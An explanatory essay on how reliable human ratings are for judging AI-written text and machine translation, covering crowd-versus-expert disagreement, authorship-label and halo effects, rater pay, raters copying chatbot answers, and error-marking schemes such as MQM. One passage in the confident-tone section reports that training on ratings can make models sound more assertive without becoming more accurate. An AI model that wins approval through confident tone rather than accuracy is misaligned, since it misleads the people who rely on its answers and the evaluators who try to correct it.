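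Empathy is harder to check. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared crowd and expert ratings of 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The ratings covered 21 questions, such as whether the supporter validated the other person's emotions. The three experts, two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar, were among the paper's authors. Their median agreement with one another was 0.58 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones, while the crowd's median agreement with them was 0.33.

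Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed, one thought it validated the speaker's emotions, one thought it encouraged the speaker to say more, and one thought it showed understanding. One set of raters had up to an hour of training with feedback and still fell short of the experts, even on whether a reply tried to explore the other person's feelings.

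For one group of conversations, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of nine questions, the crowd came closer to these ratings than the experts did, with a median agreement of 0.33 against 0.11. If the aim is to predict whether a reply makes someone feel understood, the crowd may be the better guide. But the researchers suggest that support-seekers and crowdworkers may both have given generous marks out of politeness. The experts could also be right about what good support looks like, even if people don't feel its benefit immediately. The study has no record of how the support-seekers fared afterwards, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

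Crowdworkers may sometimes differ from experts mostly because one group marks more strictly. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) re-examined 1,600 news summaries that MTurk workers and experts had rated. On fluency, Krippendorff's alpha between the crowd and the experts was −0.39. Alpha can fall below zero when one group gives lower marks throughout, even if both groups would rank the summaries in the same order. The definition of fluency required correct capitalisation, but all the summaries were in lower case. A worker who applied the definition literally would have marked down every summary, and an expert who ignored the missing capitals would have disagreed each time. Alpha alone can't show whether this happened, or who misjudged the text.

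The inference is weakest when a text is meant to please ordinary readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), language models and trained writers imitated well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Two groups, 28 graduates of creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific, then chose the better-written excerpt from each pair without knowing who wrote which.

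When the models generated text from a prompt alone, the graduates strongly preferred the human writers (odds ratio 0.13, where 1 means no preference and values above 1 favour AI), while the general readers preferred the AI text (1.82). The more confidently a detection program classed a text as AI-written, the less likely the graduates were to choose it, but the general readers showed no such aversion. After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, the program flagged only 3% of its excerpts, and both groups preferred the AI text.

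The graduates were evidently responding to something real in the prompted texts, such as a high density of clichés. The general readers either didn't notice it or didn't mind, which is hard to call a mistake if the claim is about what the public enjoys. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) recruited 131 lay judges alongside its experts because expert writers don't always represent readers. The graduates in Chakrabarty's study had also written the human excerpts, although nobody judged their own, so they may have favoured the kind of prose they were trained to write.

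Still, the general readers' choices in the first comparison agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.08. A study with 516 readers can detect a shared preference among people who disagree this much, but the usual three workers per item would often miss it. Readers' preference for a text is also not evidence that the text is accurate. Travellers are the audience for hotel highlights, for instance, but few would compare a highlight with the full description before deciding that they liked it.

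## What besides the text changes a rating?

Even a rater who sees every fault in a text may rate it differently if they hear that an AI wrote it, see it next to a better one, or have to hurry. Sometimes raters let a chatbot choose the answer.

These influences can add noise or bias. Noise pushes some ratings up and others down, so it mostly cancels out in a large average. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove bias, which pushes them in one direction and does the most harm when it affects one system more than another. Length, formatting and a confident tone can also bias raters, but those are part of the text.

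The hypothetical team gave system A 4.1 and system B 3.8, with 300 ratings each. If ratings typically differ from the average by one point and are independent of one another, chance alone would typically shift the gap by about 0.08. With 1,200 ratings per system, that would fall to 0.04. But if the raters had heard that B was an outdated model and lowered its ratings by 0.3 on average for that reason, the whole gap would be due to bias, and collecting more ratings would not reduce it.

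### What people hear about a model

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how much a description of a chatbot changes people's opinion of it. They recruited 162 US workers on Prolific and assigned each worker one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. A web page introduced the model with a name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of the workers, described a stronger model from the same family for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. Someone using GPT-3.5, for instance, might believe it was GPT-5.

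The workers rated the chatbot before and after using it for three tasks: recreating a picture, writing to an employer about a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of letters. These were their average ratings beforehand:

| Description of the model | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

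According to one sentence in the paper, this first questionnaire came before the web page, in which case the page couldn't have caused the differences. That sentence is probably a mistake. The rest of the paper is written as if the page came first, and a gap in perceived intelligence as large as the one between the oversold and undersold groups would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0009).

After the tasks, the undersold group raised its ratings and the oversold group lowered them. Even the workers with an accurate description were slightly disappointed. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not close. They give the later ratings as changes rather than new averages, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap remained.

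The quality of the finished work depended on the model people actually used. GPT-5 scored every submission, and each step up to a stronger model raised the scores by 0.44 standard deviations. The description had no statistically significant effect on the scores (0.14), but it did change how people worked on the letter task. There, the oversold group sent more messages, wrote shorter ones, and stayed closer to the chatbot's wording.

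Quality hardly predicted changes in workers' opinions of the chatbot, with standardized coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 for the two questionnaires, neither significant. Workers who became more confident in doing the tasks with the chatbot thought better of it afterwards (0.47 and 0.36), and so did those who felt it had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50). The last result is not very surprising, since finding a chatbot better than expected is nearly the same as thinking better of it. The weak result for quality may partly reflect the scoring, because GPT-5's scores had an average correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, and such a rough measure can hide a real link.

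These workers rated a chatbot after a whole session with it, whereas crowdworkers usually score single texts without knowing the source. The experiment therefore can't show that blind ratings of summaries have the same problem. It is more relevant to satisfaction surveys and ratings inside an app, where people know which model they are using. A model's reputation biases such ratings because it gives many users the same expectations. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring expectations along with the rating. Hiding the name may not be enough if raters can recognize a model by its style.

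### Who raters think wrote the text

In 2026, newspapers reported that readers preferred AI-written stories, especially when they wrongly believed a person had written them. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes*, for example, covered a study of 1,682 people by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. *Bot or not*, apparently an earlier version of the same research, describes an experiment with 1,498 adults from Prolific. Each read one story, written by either a person or ChatGPT. Half were told a person had written it and half were told ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true.

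Readers found ChatGPT's stories better and more absorbing. But they also rated a story higher on both counts if they believed a person wrote it. The experiment compared people who had seen different labels, so it didn't test whether readers change their minds about a story after learning who wrote it.

The effect of the label is easier to trust than the preference for ChatGPT, because the same stories carried both labels. The published study used only three stories by people and three by ChatGPT. If the three human stories happened to be dull, the researchers would need more stories, rather than more readers, to find out whether that explains the preference.

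Other research mostly supports the label effect. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports on 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, the researchers used poetry and prose, different emotional tones, and characters that included animals and robots. Readers consistently rated writing lower when they believed it was by AI.

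*Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of authorship labels on ratings. Its readers gave short stories an average of 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. The gap between the two labels is about 0.14 standard deviations, and a study with roughly 250 readers in three groups would usually miss an effect that small. The result is therefore compatible with a modest penalty for AI authorship, but not a very large one.

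Some readers seem to rate the author along with the text. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one participant, after learning that a report was entirely human-written, said they had rated it highly because the author seemed intelligent and sincere. LLM judges can have a similar bias. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that language models' choices between texts shifted with the stated author, even when the labels were simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

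A label saying whether a person or a machine wrote a text biases ratings, because it shifts most readers' ratings in the same direction. Researchers can omit the label, but raters may still guess the source. If their guesses vary as much as the workers' guesses did in Clark and colleagues' study, they add noise. But if most raters recognize one system's style as artificial and dislike it for that reason, the ratings will be biased even without a label.

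### One text, two texts or several

The rating form can change the result even when raters don't know who wrote each text. In Karpinska and colleagues' study, crowdworkers rated GPT-2's stories as far more relevant than teachers did, except when each was shown beside a human-written story. This is bias rather than random error, because more workers using the same form would probably have rated the stories just as highly.

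Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, compared four formats on the same eight texts. The texts were answers to a question about a page on their organisation's intranet, a good one and a bad one from each of four models. Twenty people judged them in an office under supervision, five per format:

- One group rated each text on a scale.
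- Another answered yes or no to whether each text met a criterion.
- A third chose the better text from each of the 28 possible pairs.
- The last group saw four texts at a time and picked the best and the worst.

GPT-4 came first overall and Mistral last in every format. Luminous came second in the pairwise comparison, while Llama 2 came second in the other three formats. With five people per format, this difference could easily reflect who was in each group. The paper also reports no correlation between the pairwise and best-worst rankings of the four models, which is hard to reconcile with these results, so its correlations deserve some caution.

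GPT-4 had the highest average rating, but the highest-rated text in every format came from Luminous or Llama 2. GPT-4 won because its bad answer was rated nearly as high as its good one, while the other models' bad answers pulled down their averages. If the researchers had used only each model's best answer, GPT-4 would probably have lost. More raters wouldn't have changed this, because the effect comes from which texts the researchers chose.

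The pairwise comparison also took more work than the scale, averaging 61 minutes against 26. Three of the five people who did the pairwise comparison found it tedious or exhausting, and some participants began to skim. Popp and colleagues estimate that a proper comparison of the eight texts would need 13 people and €69 with the scale, against 187 people and €2,297 with pairs. These estimates rest on very small groups, but judging every pair becomes expensive as the number of texts grows.

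The order of presentation also matters. Suppose some raters tend to favour whichever text they read first. This biases the ratings towards system A if its text always comes first, but only adds noise if the software shuffles the order for every rater. Popp and colleagues shuffled the texts, which protected their results from this bias, but they can't say how large the effect of order would have been.

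Some studies don't randomize the order of tasks or texts. In Morabito's study, all the workers did the letter task last, and the description of the model affected their behaviour most on that task. This could be because they had already spent time with the chatbot, or because the letter task was the most open-ended. In Karpinska's study, teachers rated the human stories a week before GPT-2's. If they became stricter in between, part of the gap between the two sets of ratings would come from the order.

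### Pay, time and training

For Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. These workers work on AI systems through contractors, and not all of them rate text. Their median pay was $15 an hour. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid when no tasks were available.

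Many of the workers had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of these felt it was often too short for accurate work. About 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for.

The survey's organisers conclude that such conditions make AI systems riskier. This is plausible, but the survey recorded workers' opinions and didn't check their ratings. A direct test would randomly assign workers to different pay rates or time limits and have them rate texts with known faults.

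Earlier studies give only indirect evidence about the effect of pay. Many of Karpinska and colleagues' workers rushed, perhaps because they were paid per task. But better pay may not be enough to prevent mistakes, since Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers did far worse than the experienced ones for the same pay.

Hurried workers who click anywhere add mostly noise, but those who fall back on a shortcut can add bias, which recruiting more workers won't remove. For example, if the workers in the hotel study rejected details that they couldn't find quickly, they would have penalised any system that picked out details from deep in a description. Unclear instructions can also cause noise or bias. If workers each interpret "accurate" in their own way, the result is mostly noise, but if nearly all of them take it to mean "well written", the ratings will be biased.

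### Workers who let AI answer

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that as many as 40% of MTurk workers used language models on a task that involved summarising texts. The share may well be lower among raters who click on the better of two answers, because a chatbot saves them less effort.

Raters employed to improve chatbots also use AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. One said people were let go for using AI "all the time", and another shared what appeared to be their own termination letter. These accounts show that the practice occurs, but not how often.

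Other contractors review the work for signs of AI, such as repetitive words, certain punctuation and suspicious speed. They are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. Most of these signs are useless when a worker answers only with a single click.

Cox also interviewed a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and said they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Random choices make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose careful readers would prefer system A in 70% of comparisons. If a fifth of all answers are random, A's expected share drops to 66%. A larger sample would show more reliably that A is ahead, but the expected share would still be 66%. Deliberately wrong answers lower the share by twice as much, so a tenth of them would have the same effect.

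Workers who copy a chatbot's answers bias the result towards the chatbot's choices and can reverse it. If a chatbot chooses A in only 20% of comparisons and half of the workers copy it, A's share falls from 70% to 45% and B wins. Copying would also make an LLM judge look more accurate than it is when checked against human ratings, because some of the "human" ratings would come from a similar model.

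### Detecting copied answers without an answer key

Agreement between workers doesn't show that they answered for themselves, because two workers who copy the same chatbot will also agree. Zhang, Pang and colleagues adapt peer prediction, a family of methods that score workers by how their answers relate to those of their peers. They have a language model answer the same questions, then look for agreement among workers that the model's answers can't explain. This doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

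Suppose workers compare pairs of summaries, and the model picks A in 100 of these pairs. Careful readers would pick A in 70 of them and B in 30. The method compares a worker's answer on one pair with a colleague's answer on the same pair, then with the colleague's answer on a different pair from the same 100. The worker's score is the first rate of agreement minus the second. With a careful colleague, four imaginary workers would score as follows:

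| Worker | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement on different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 100% | 58% | 0.42 |
| Copies the model | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always picks the worse text | 0% | 42% | −0.42 |

The careful worker scores well because the worker and the colleague choose B on the same 30 pairs. The copier always chooses A, so it doesn't matter which pairs are compared. The method repeats this comparison for the pairs where the model picked B and combines the results. Real workers agree less consistently, so their scores would be closer together.

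The researchers tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels with five types of language model. After allowing for what the researchers' own model could predict, people's answers had more in common with one another than the models' answers did. This held consistently when the hypothetical cheat used the same model as the researchers. The method also found cheats in mixed crowds more robustly than the alternatives did, but the cheats were simulated. It may miss workers who form their own opinion and then selectively change their answers to match a chatbot's.

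A worker's score also depends on the other workers. If most of them copy the model, a careful worker has few people to agree with on the 30 exceptions and will score close to zero. Someone who reads every text but has unusual taste, or who sincerely agrees with the model each time, will also score close to zero. A low score is therefore a reason to check a worker's answers more closely, but weak grounds for refusing to pay them.

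## If each quality is rated separately, are the ratings separate?

Often they aren't, because a rater's general impression of a text may influence every rating. Someone who enjoys reading a summary may rate its accuracy highly without checking the facts. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It is a problem for the invented team from the first section, because the obvious way to decompose the gap between 4.1 and 3.8 is to ask about each quality in turn. If A then beats B on both fluency and accuracy, A may be better at both, or it may only be more fluent, with raters scoring its accuracy higher as a result.

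### A simple model of the halo effect

Suppose that each rating is the sum of three parts:

rating on criterion *k* = true quality *k* + *h* × general impression + noise

Here *k* is any criterion on the form. If *k* is accuracy, for example, the true quality is how accurate the text really is. The general impression is how much the rater likes the text as a whole, and it is the same for every criterion. The noise differs from one rating to the next. The strength of the halo is *h*. When *h* is 0, the impression has no effect, and when *h* is 1, it counts as much as the true quality.

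If the parts are independent and each has a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely values spread around their average), then a rating has a variance of 1 + *h*² + 1. The ratings for accuracy and fluency share only the general impression, so their covariance is *h*² and their correlation is *h*² / (*h*² + 2).

| Strength of the halo (*h*) | Correlation between ratings of two unrelated qualities | Share of a rating's variance that comes from the true quality |
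|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1/6 |

Adding raters helps only if their impressions differ. Suppose *h* is 1 and the team averages five people's ratings. If their impressions are independent, they partly cancel out and the correlation falls to 0.14. If the same polished prose impresses all five equally, only the noise cancels out and the correlation rises to 0.45.

A correlation alone can't show that there is a halo, because the qualities may really occur together. Suppose *h* is 0, but true accuracy and true fluency correlate at 0.67 because good systems tend to be good at both. With the same noise as before, the ratings correlate at 0.33, just as they do when the qualities are unrelated and the halo has strength 1.

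### Correlated ratings in a public dataset

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński et al., 2020) contains ratings of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote for the same 100 news articles. Five MTurk workers and three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria: coherence (whether the sentences formed an organised whole), consistency (whether the facts matched the article), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (whether the summary picked out the important content).

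Three of the summaries describe a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover. One is good. One has the facts wrong and reports that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". The third is accurate but repeats itself, with the incident "caught on camera camera camera". These are their average scores:

| Summary | Raters | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
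| Good | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Good | Workers | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Wrong facts | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Wrong facts | Workers | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Repetitive | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Repetitive | Workers | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The experts gave the repetitive summary full marks for consistency and very low marks for fluency, while the workers' scores for it differ by only 0.4. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that overall quality may have biased the workers' scores on each criterion. Their evidence beyond this example is indirect, because it shows that workers disagreed with one another by similar amounts on all four criteria, not that one worker's four scores moved together.

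Random clicking would also produce averages near the middle of the scale. However, the workers' agreement coefficient was 0.49, higher than the 0.41 the experts reached before reviewing their disagreements. The workers apparently responded to something in common, but not to what the experts saw, since the two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, looked for overlapping criteria in the experts' ratings. They used a multitrait-multimethod table, a tool from psychological testing. If the criteria are distinct, different people's ratings of one quality should correlate strongly, and one person's ratings of different qualities should correlate much less. The table includes these figures:

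| Ratings compared | Correlation (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|
| Coherence, two experts | 0.69–0.81 |
| Relevance, two experts | 0.72–0.79 |
| Coherence and relevance, same expert | 0.65–0.71 |
| Coherence from one expert, relevance from another | 0.56–0.74 |
| Coherence and consistency, same expert | 0.09–0.41 |

Coherence and consistency pass the test, but coherence and relevance barely do. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the experts may have rated a single underlying characteristic under both names. (Kendall's tau compares rankings, so these figures can't be converted into a value of *h*.)

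The correlation between coherence and relevance ratings averages 0.67 when the same expert gives both and 0.65 when different experts give them. If each expert's private impression had linked the two criteria, the difference should be larger. The experts may instead have shared an impression, perhaps because they saw one another's scores during the review, or the two qualities may really be linked. But the test is weak, because the figures appear to compare systems rather than single summaries, and a rater's passing impressions would mostly cancel out in a system's average.

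A real link between coherence and relevance is quite plausible here. One system just copies the first three sentences of the article, and the experts gave it 4.16 for coherence and 4.14 for relevance. News articles usually open with the main facts in connected prose, so the copied sentences are both relevant and coherent.

To tell a halo from a real link between qualities, researchers have to change something, such as the rating form, and see which ratings change. Gehrmann and colleagues report that ratings become less correlated when raters judge each criterion in a separate task. The texts are the same, so a real link between their qualities can't explain the drop. Separate tasks cost more, though, because someone has to read every text again for each criterion.

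Researchers can also change what raters believe about a text. In *The human-authorship halo*, judgments on most criteria, including voice and fit to the genre, shifted in favour of whichever text was labelled as human-written. The label had much less effect on judgments of clarity and coherence, so a halo need not affect every criterion equally.

### Answers to the wrong question

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) changed the request that a text was supposed to answer. They collected 900 responses to requests for a news summary, a product description or step-by-step instructions. Four language models wrote most of the responses, and people wrote the rest. The raters were native English speakers from Prolific with perfect approval ratings. They saw two responses at a time and earned a median of over £13 an hour.

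One group rated each response overall from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. A separate group answered yes or no for each of ten types of error: whether the response was harmful, had bad grammar or spelling, went beyond what a chatbot should do, repeated itself, refused a reasonable request, ignored the required format, strayed off topic, got facts wrong, misrepresented information in the request, or contradicted itself.

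As an attention check, the researchers sometimes replaced one of the two responses with one the same model had written for a different request. For example, a worker might see a gin recipe under a question about changing a tyre. Workers rated the misplaced response below the other one more than 97% of the time.

Workers also correctly marked misplaced responses as off topic and inconsistent with the request more often, and they correctly reported no more repetition, refusals or formatting errors than usual. But they reported more factual errors and self-contradiction, even though moving a recipe to another question can't make it less true or less consistent with itself. The instructions had told workers to judge the facts regardless of the request.

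Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed a bad first impression and then assumed that the response had other faults. Confusion about the questions could have the same effect. A worker might call a correct gin recipe "factually incorrect" because the request was about tyres, or take "contradicts itself" to mean "contradicts the request". Under either explanation, the workers didn't keep the criteria distinct. In the model, *h* would be close to 0 for repetition, which is visible on the page, and higher for factual accuracy, which takes effort to check.

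### What the overall ratings reflected

Hosking and colleagues also tested how well the ten error types predicted the other group's overall ratings. They used Lasso regression to estimate how much each type of error lowers the overall rating. Lasso gives a weight of zero to error types that add little to the prediction.

Six of the ten error types received a weight. The other four each occurred in less than 1% of responses, so the overall ratings covered the more common errors. Refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller weights, which suggests a system can get facts wrong without lowering its overall rating much.

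Lasso tends to drop rare errors, even serious ones, because they explain little of the variation between responses, so the zero weights don't mean that people are indifferent to harmful text. The weight for factual errors may be weak because the first group didn't notice these errors or didn't care about them. The second group may also have marked the wrong responses, which would weaken any link between the two sets of ratings.

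The agreement figures don't rule this out. Hosking and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, an agreement coefficient that gives higher values than kappa when one answer is much more common than the other. It ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, which the researchers call good. But two raters who each marked 15% of responses at random would reach about 0.66, so the figure for factual errors is weak evidence that workers marked the same errors.

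The workers who checked for errors also gave an overall rating at the end. Their ratings tracked almost every type of error more closely than the ratings of workers who hadn't seen the list. Workers without the list put Falcon 40B narrowly ahead of MPT 30B, at 3.79 against 3.76, while those with it put MPT ahead, at 3.77 against 3.66. The workers with the list had found that 8% of Falcon's responses misrepresented the request, compared with 3% of MPT's, so the list may have drawn their attention to this weakness. A team that adds criteria to its form may therefore change the overall rating it wanted to explain.

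### Confident text and factual errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the responses to see whether it was a confounder. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. This produced 1,500 responses to the same three kinds of request. Separate groups of workers gave overall ratings, checked for errors, and rated how assertive and complex each response was.

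A model that tries to sound authoritative may really make more mistakes, so the researchers needed an estimate of the true error rates. They checked 300 responses themselves. The table gives the share of responses with each type of error, leaving out refusals:

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, workers | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresents the request, workers | Misrepresents the request, researchers |
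|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Workers reported the fewest factual errors in the authoritative responses, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in those responses as in the cautious ones. A developer who relied on the workers' error reports would have chosen the wrong tone. The cautious responses may have had fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

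The researchers' figures are only estimates. If they spread their 300 checks evenly, each tone had about 60 responses, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is about seven responses. They also knew the hypothesis and could see the tone as they read. But workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers in every row, and the gap was widest for authoritative text.

Assertiveness correlated with the overall rating at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. Workers may like a confident tone, or better responses may simply sound more confident. If the first explanation is right, training on such ratings could make models more assertive without making them more accurate. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary, because the models differed in other ways too.

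All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so current models could have quite different error rates. The effect of tone is more likely to persist because it depends on readers as well as the model.

### Asking workers to mark the errors

A rater who has to point to an error can't rely as easily on a general impression. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, used this idea in a scheme called Scarecrow. Workers highlight the smallest stretch of text that contains a problem, put it in one of ten categories, grade its severity from 1 to 3 and explain what is wrong:

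- **Language errors:** bad grammar or usage, redundancy, straying from the prompt, self-contradiction, and incoherence.
- **Factual errors:** bad maths, violations of common sense (such as a dress made at a spa), and mistakes that an encyclopedia would correct (such as a Japanese prime minister called Justin Trudeau).
- **Reader issues:** technical jargon, and claims that the reader would need to look up. These aren't necessarily errors.

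The researchers paid workers $40 to complete training and a test, and admitted those who scored at least 90 out of 100. Ten workers then marked each paragraph, and each worker was paid $3.50 per paragraph. In all, workers marked more than 41,000 stretches of text in about 1,300 paragraphs of news, some written by people and the rest by four models ranging from GPT-2 Small to GPT-3.

The marks showed progress much more specifically than an overall rating could. Larger models made fewer encyclopedic and common-sense errors, but GPT-3 was no better than the models before it at grammar, maths or keeping to the prompt.

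Each worker missed most of what the others found. The other nine workers between them marked 88% of the words that a single worker marked as redundant, but the single worker marked only 35% of the words that the others did. For encyclopedic errors, the figures were 22% and 3%. Dou and colleagues say that a single worker finds few errors but is usually right about them. Their figures support this for redundancy, but much less for encyclopedic errors. A lone worker who spots a factual error may still be right, since the other nine may not know the fact.

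Krippendorff's alpha hides much of this disagreement. It was at least 0.71 for all eight categories of error (after the researchers dropped the mildest grammar mistakes), largely because workers agreed that many words had nothing wrong with them. Among the words that at least one worker put in a given category, the share that a second worker also put there ranged from 12% to 61% across categories.

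The rule for combining marks therefore makes a big difference. If four workers each have an independent 30% chance of noticing an error, at least one will notice it 76% of the time, but three or more will do so only 8% of the time. Hosking and colleagues used the most common answer for each response, which may explain part of the gap between the error rates based on their workers' marks and those based on their own.

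### Penalty points for translation errors

Translation researchers turn marked errors into a score with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that came out of two EU projects. It offers a long list of error types from which each team selects the ones it needs. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set out a version for general translation. Its main categories include accuracy, fluency, terminology and style. Raters mark up to five errors in each segment, which is usually a sentence or two, and each error adds penalty points:

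| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Major error, which may mislead or confuse the reader | 5 |
| Minor error, which is noticeable but doesn't mislead | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral remark, such as a personal preference | 0 |

Suppose a translation says that workers accepted an offer they rejected in the original. It also contains an awkward phrase and lacks a comma. The first rater marks all three errors, for 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1 points. The second marks only the reversed meaning, for 5 points, and the third marks only the awkward phrase, for 1 point. The translation's score is their average, about 4.0, where 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst possible. Because raters assign each error a category, the team can see that accuracy accounts for most of the penalty. But the translation looks better than it is because the third rater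 missed the reversed meaning.

### How expert marking changed the rankings

Freitag and colleagues applied this version to ten translations in each of two language directions from WMT's 2020 competition. The raters were professional translators, three per segment, who could see the whole document. For comparison, the researchers had new crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals rate the same material on a simple scale from 0 to 6. These are some of the results for Chinese to English:

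| Translation | Rank in WMT's crowd evaluation (of 9) | New crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not ranked | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 9th | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1st | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| THUNLP | 8th | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |
| DiDi | 2nd | 4.91 | 3.95 | 5.48 |
| Online-B | 5th | 4.83 | 3.89 | 5.85 |

WMT's crowdworkers had ranked a human translation last, below eight machine translations. With MQM, both human translations were rated well above every machine translation, and DiDi's system fell from second among the nine to eighth.

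Error marking doesn't fully explain the new ranking, because the raters changed along with the method. WMT's workers had also compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original. The professionals who used the simple scale saw the original and produced almost the same ranking as MQM. The new crowd workers also saw it, but they gave all ten translations very similar scores. Expertise therefore seems to explain most of the new ranking, and a team that only wants a ranking may do well enough by asking experts for a single score.

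MQM was more useful for seeing how the systems differed. In the English to German results, eTranslation had the lowest penalty for fluency errors of any machine, but Tohoku's system was clearly better on accuracy (1.40 points against 1.78) and scored better overall. But ranking the ten translations by accuracy errors gives nearly the same order as ranking them by fluency errors. Because these raters had to point to each error and name its type, the similar rankings probably reflect a real tendency for accurate translations to be fluent too, rather than a halo effect.

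But the categories are not fully independent. If one stretch of text has several errors, the rater records only the most severe. If the errors are equally severe, the rater picks the first matching category on the list, where accuracy comes before fluency. A clumsy mistranslation therefore lowers the accuracy score but may not affect the fluency score.

### Translation evaluation in 2025 and 2026

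WMT's main evaluation now relies on professionals. At WMT25, they used Error Span Annotation for most language pairs and MQM for two (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Error Span Annotation saves time by leaving out error types, and according to *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), its developers also consider it suitable for non-experts.

Zouhar and Kocmi list a forthcoming report for the 2026 competition with "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation" in its title, which suggests that raters compared several translations at once.

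In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this format with professional translators who marked English-to-Japanese translations. Showing three translations together instead of one at a time cut the average time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds. The average difference between two raters' scores fell from 20 to 17 points on a 100-point scale.

The human translation no longer ranked first in either format. It came fifth of ten when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three at a time, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system called Algharb. The study had only one human translation, and the scores near the top were close. But even trained raters who mark errors can rank translations differently depending on how many they see at once.

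### The limits of error marking

Careful marking takes a lot of time. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking needs 951 MQM ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. At 78 seconds each, the Chinese to English ratings would take one person about 80 hours per system. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) lists only seven language pairs for which WMT has public MQM data, compared with nearly 50 for the simpler Direct Assessment.

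*Beyond Prompts* (2026) presents a language-model evaluator that detects errors as well as experts do for about a twentieth of the cost. That comparison still relied on expert marks, so any faults in those marks would affect it.

Professionals miss errors too. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had highly skilled translators mark texts that WMT's raters had already marked using Error Span Annotation. The translators' marks covered 90% of the errors WMT's raters had found, but the raters' marks covered only 21% of the errors the translators found. Some of the translators' additional marks may reflect stricter taste, since we can't tell from overlap whether a disputed phrase is wrong.

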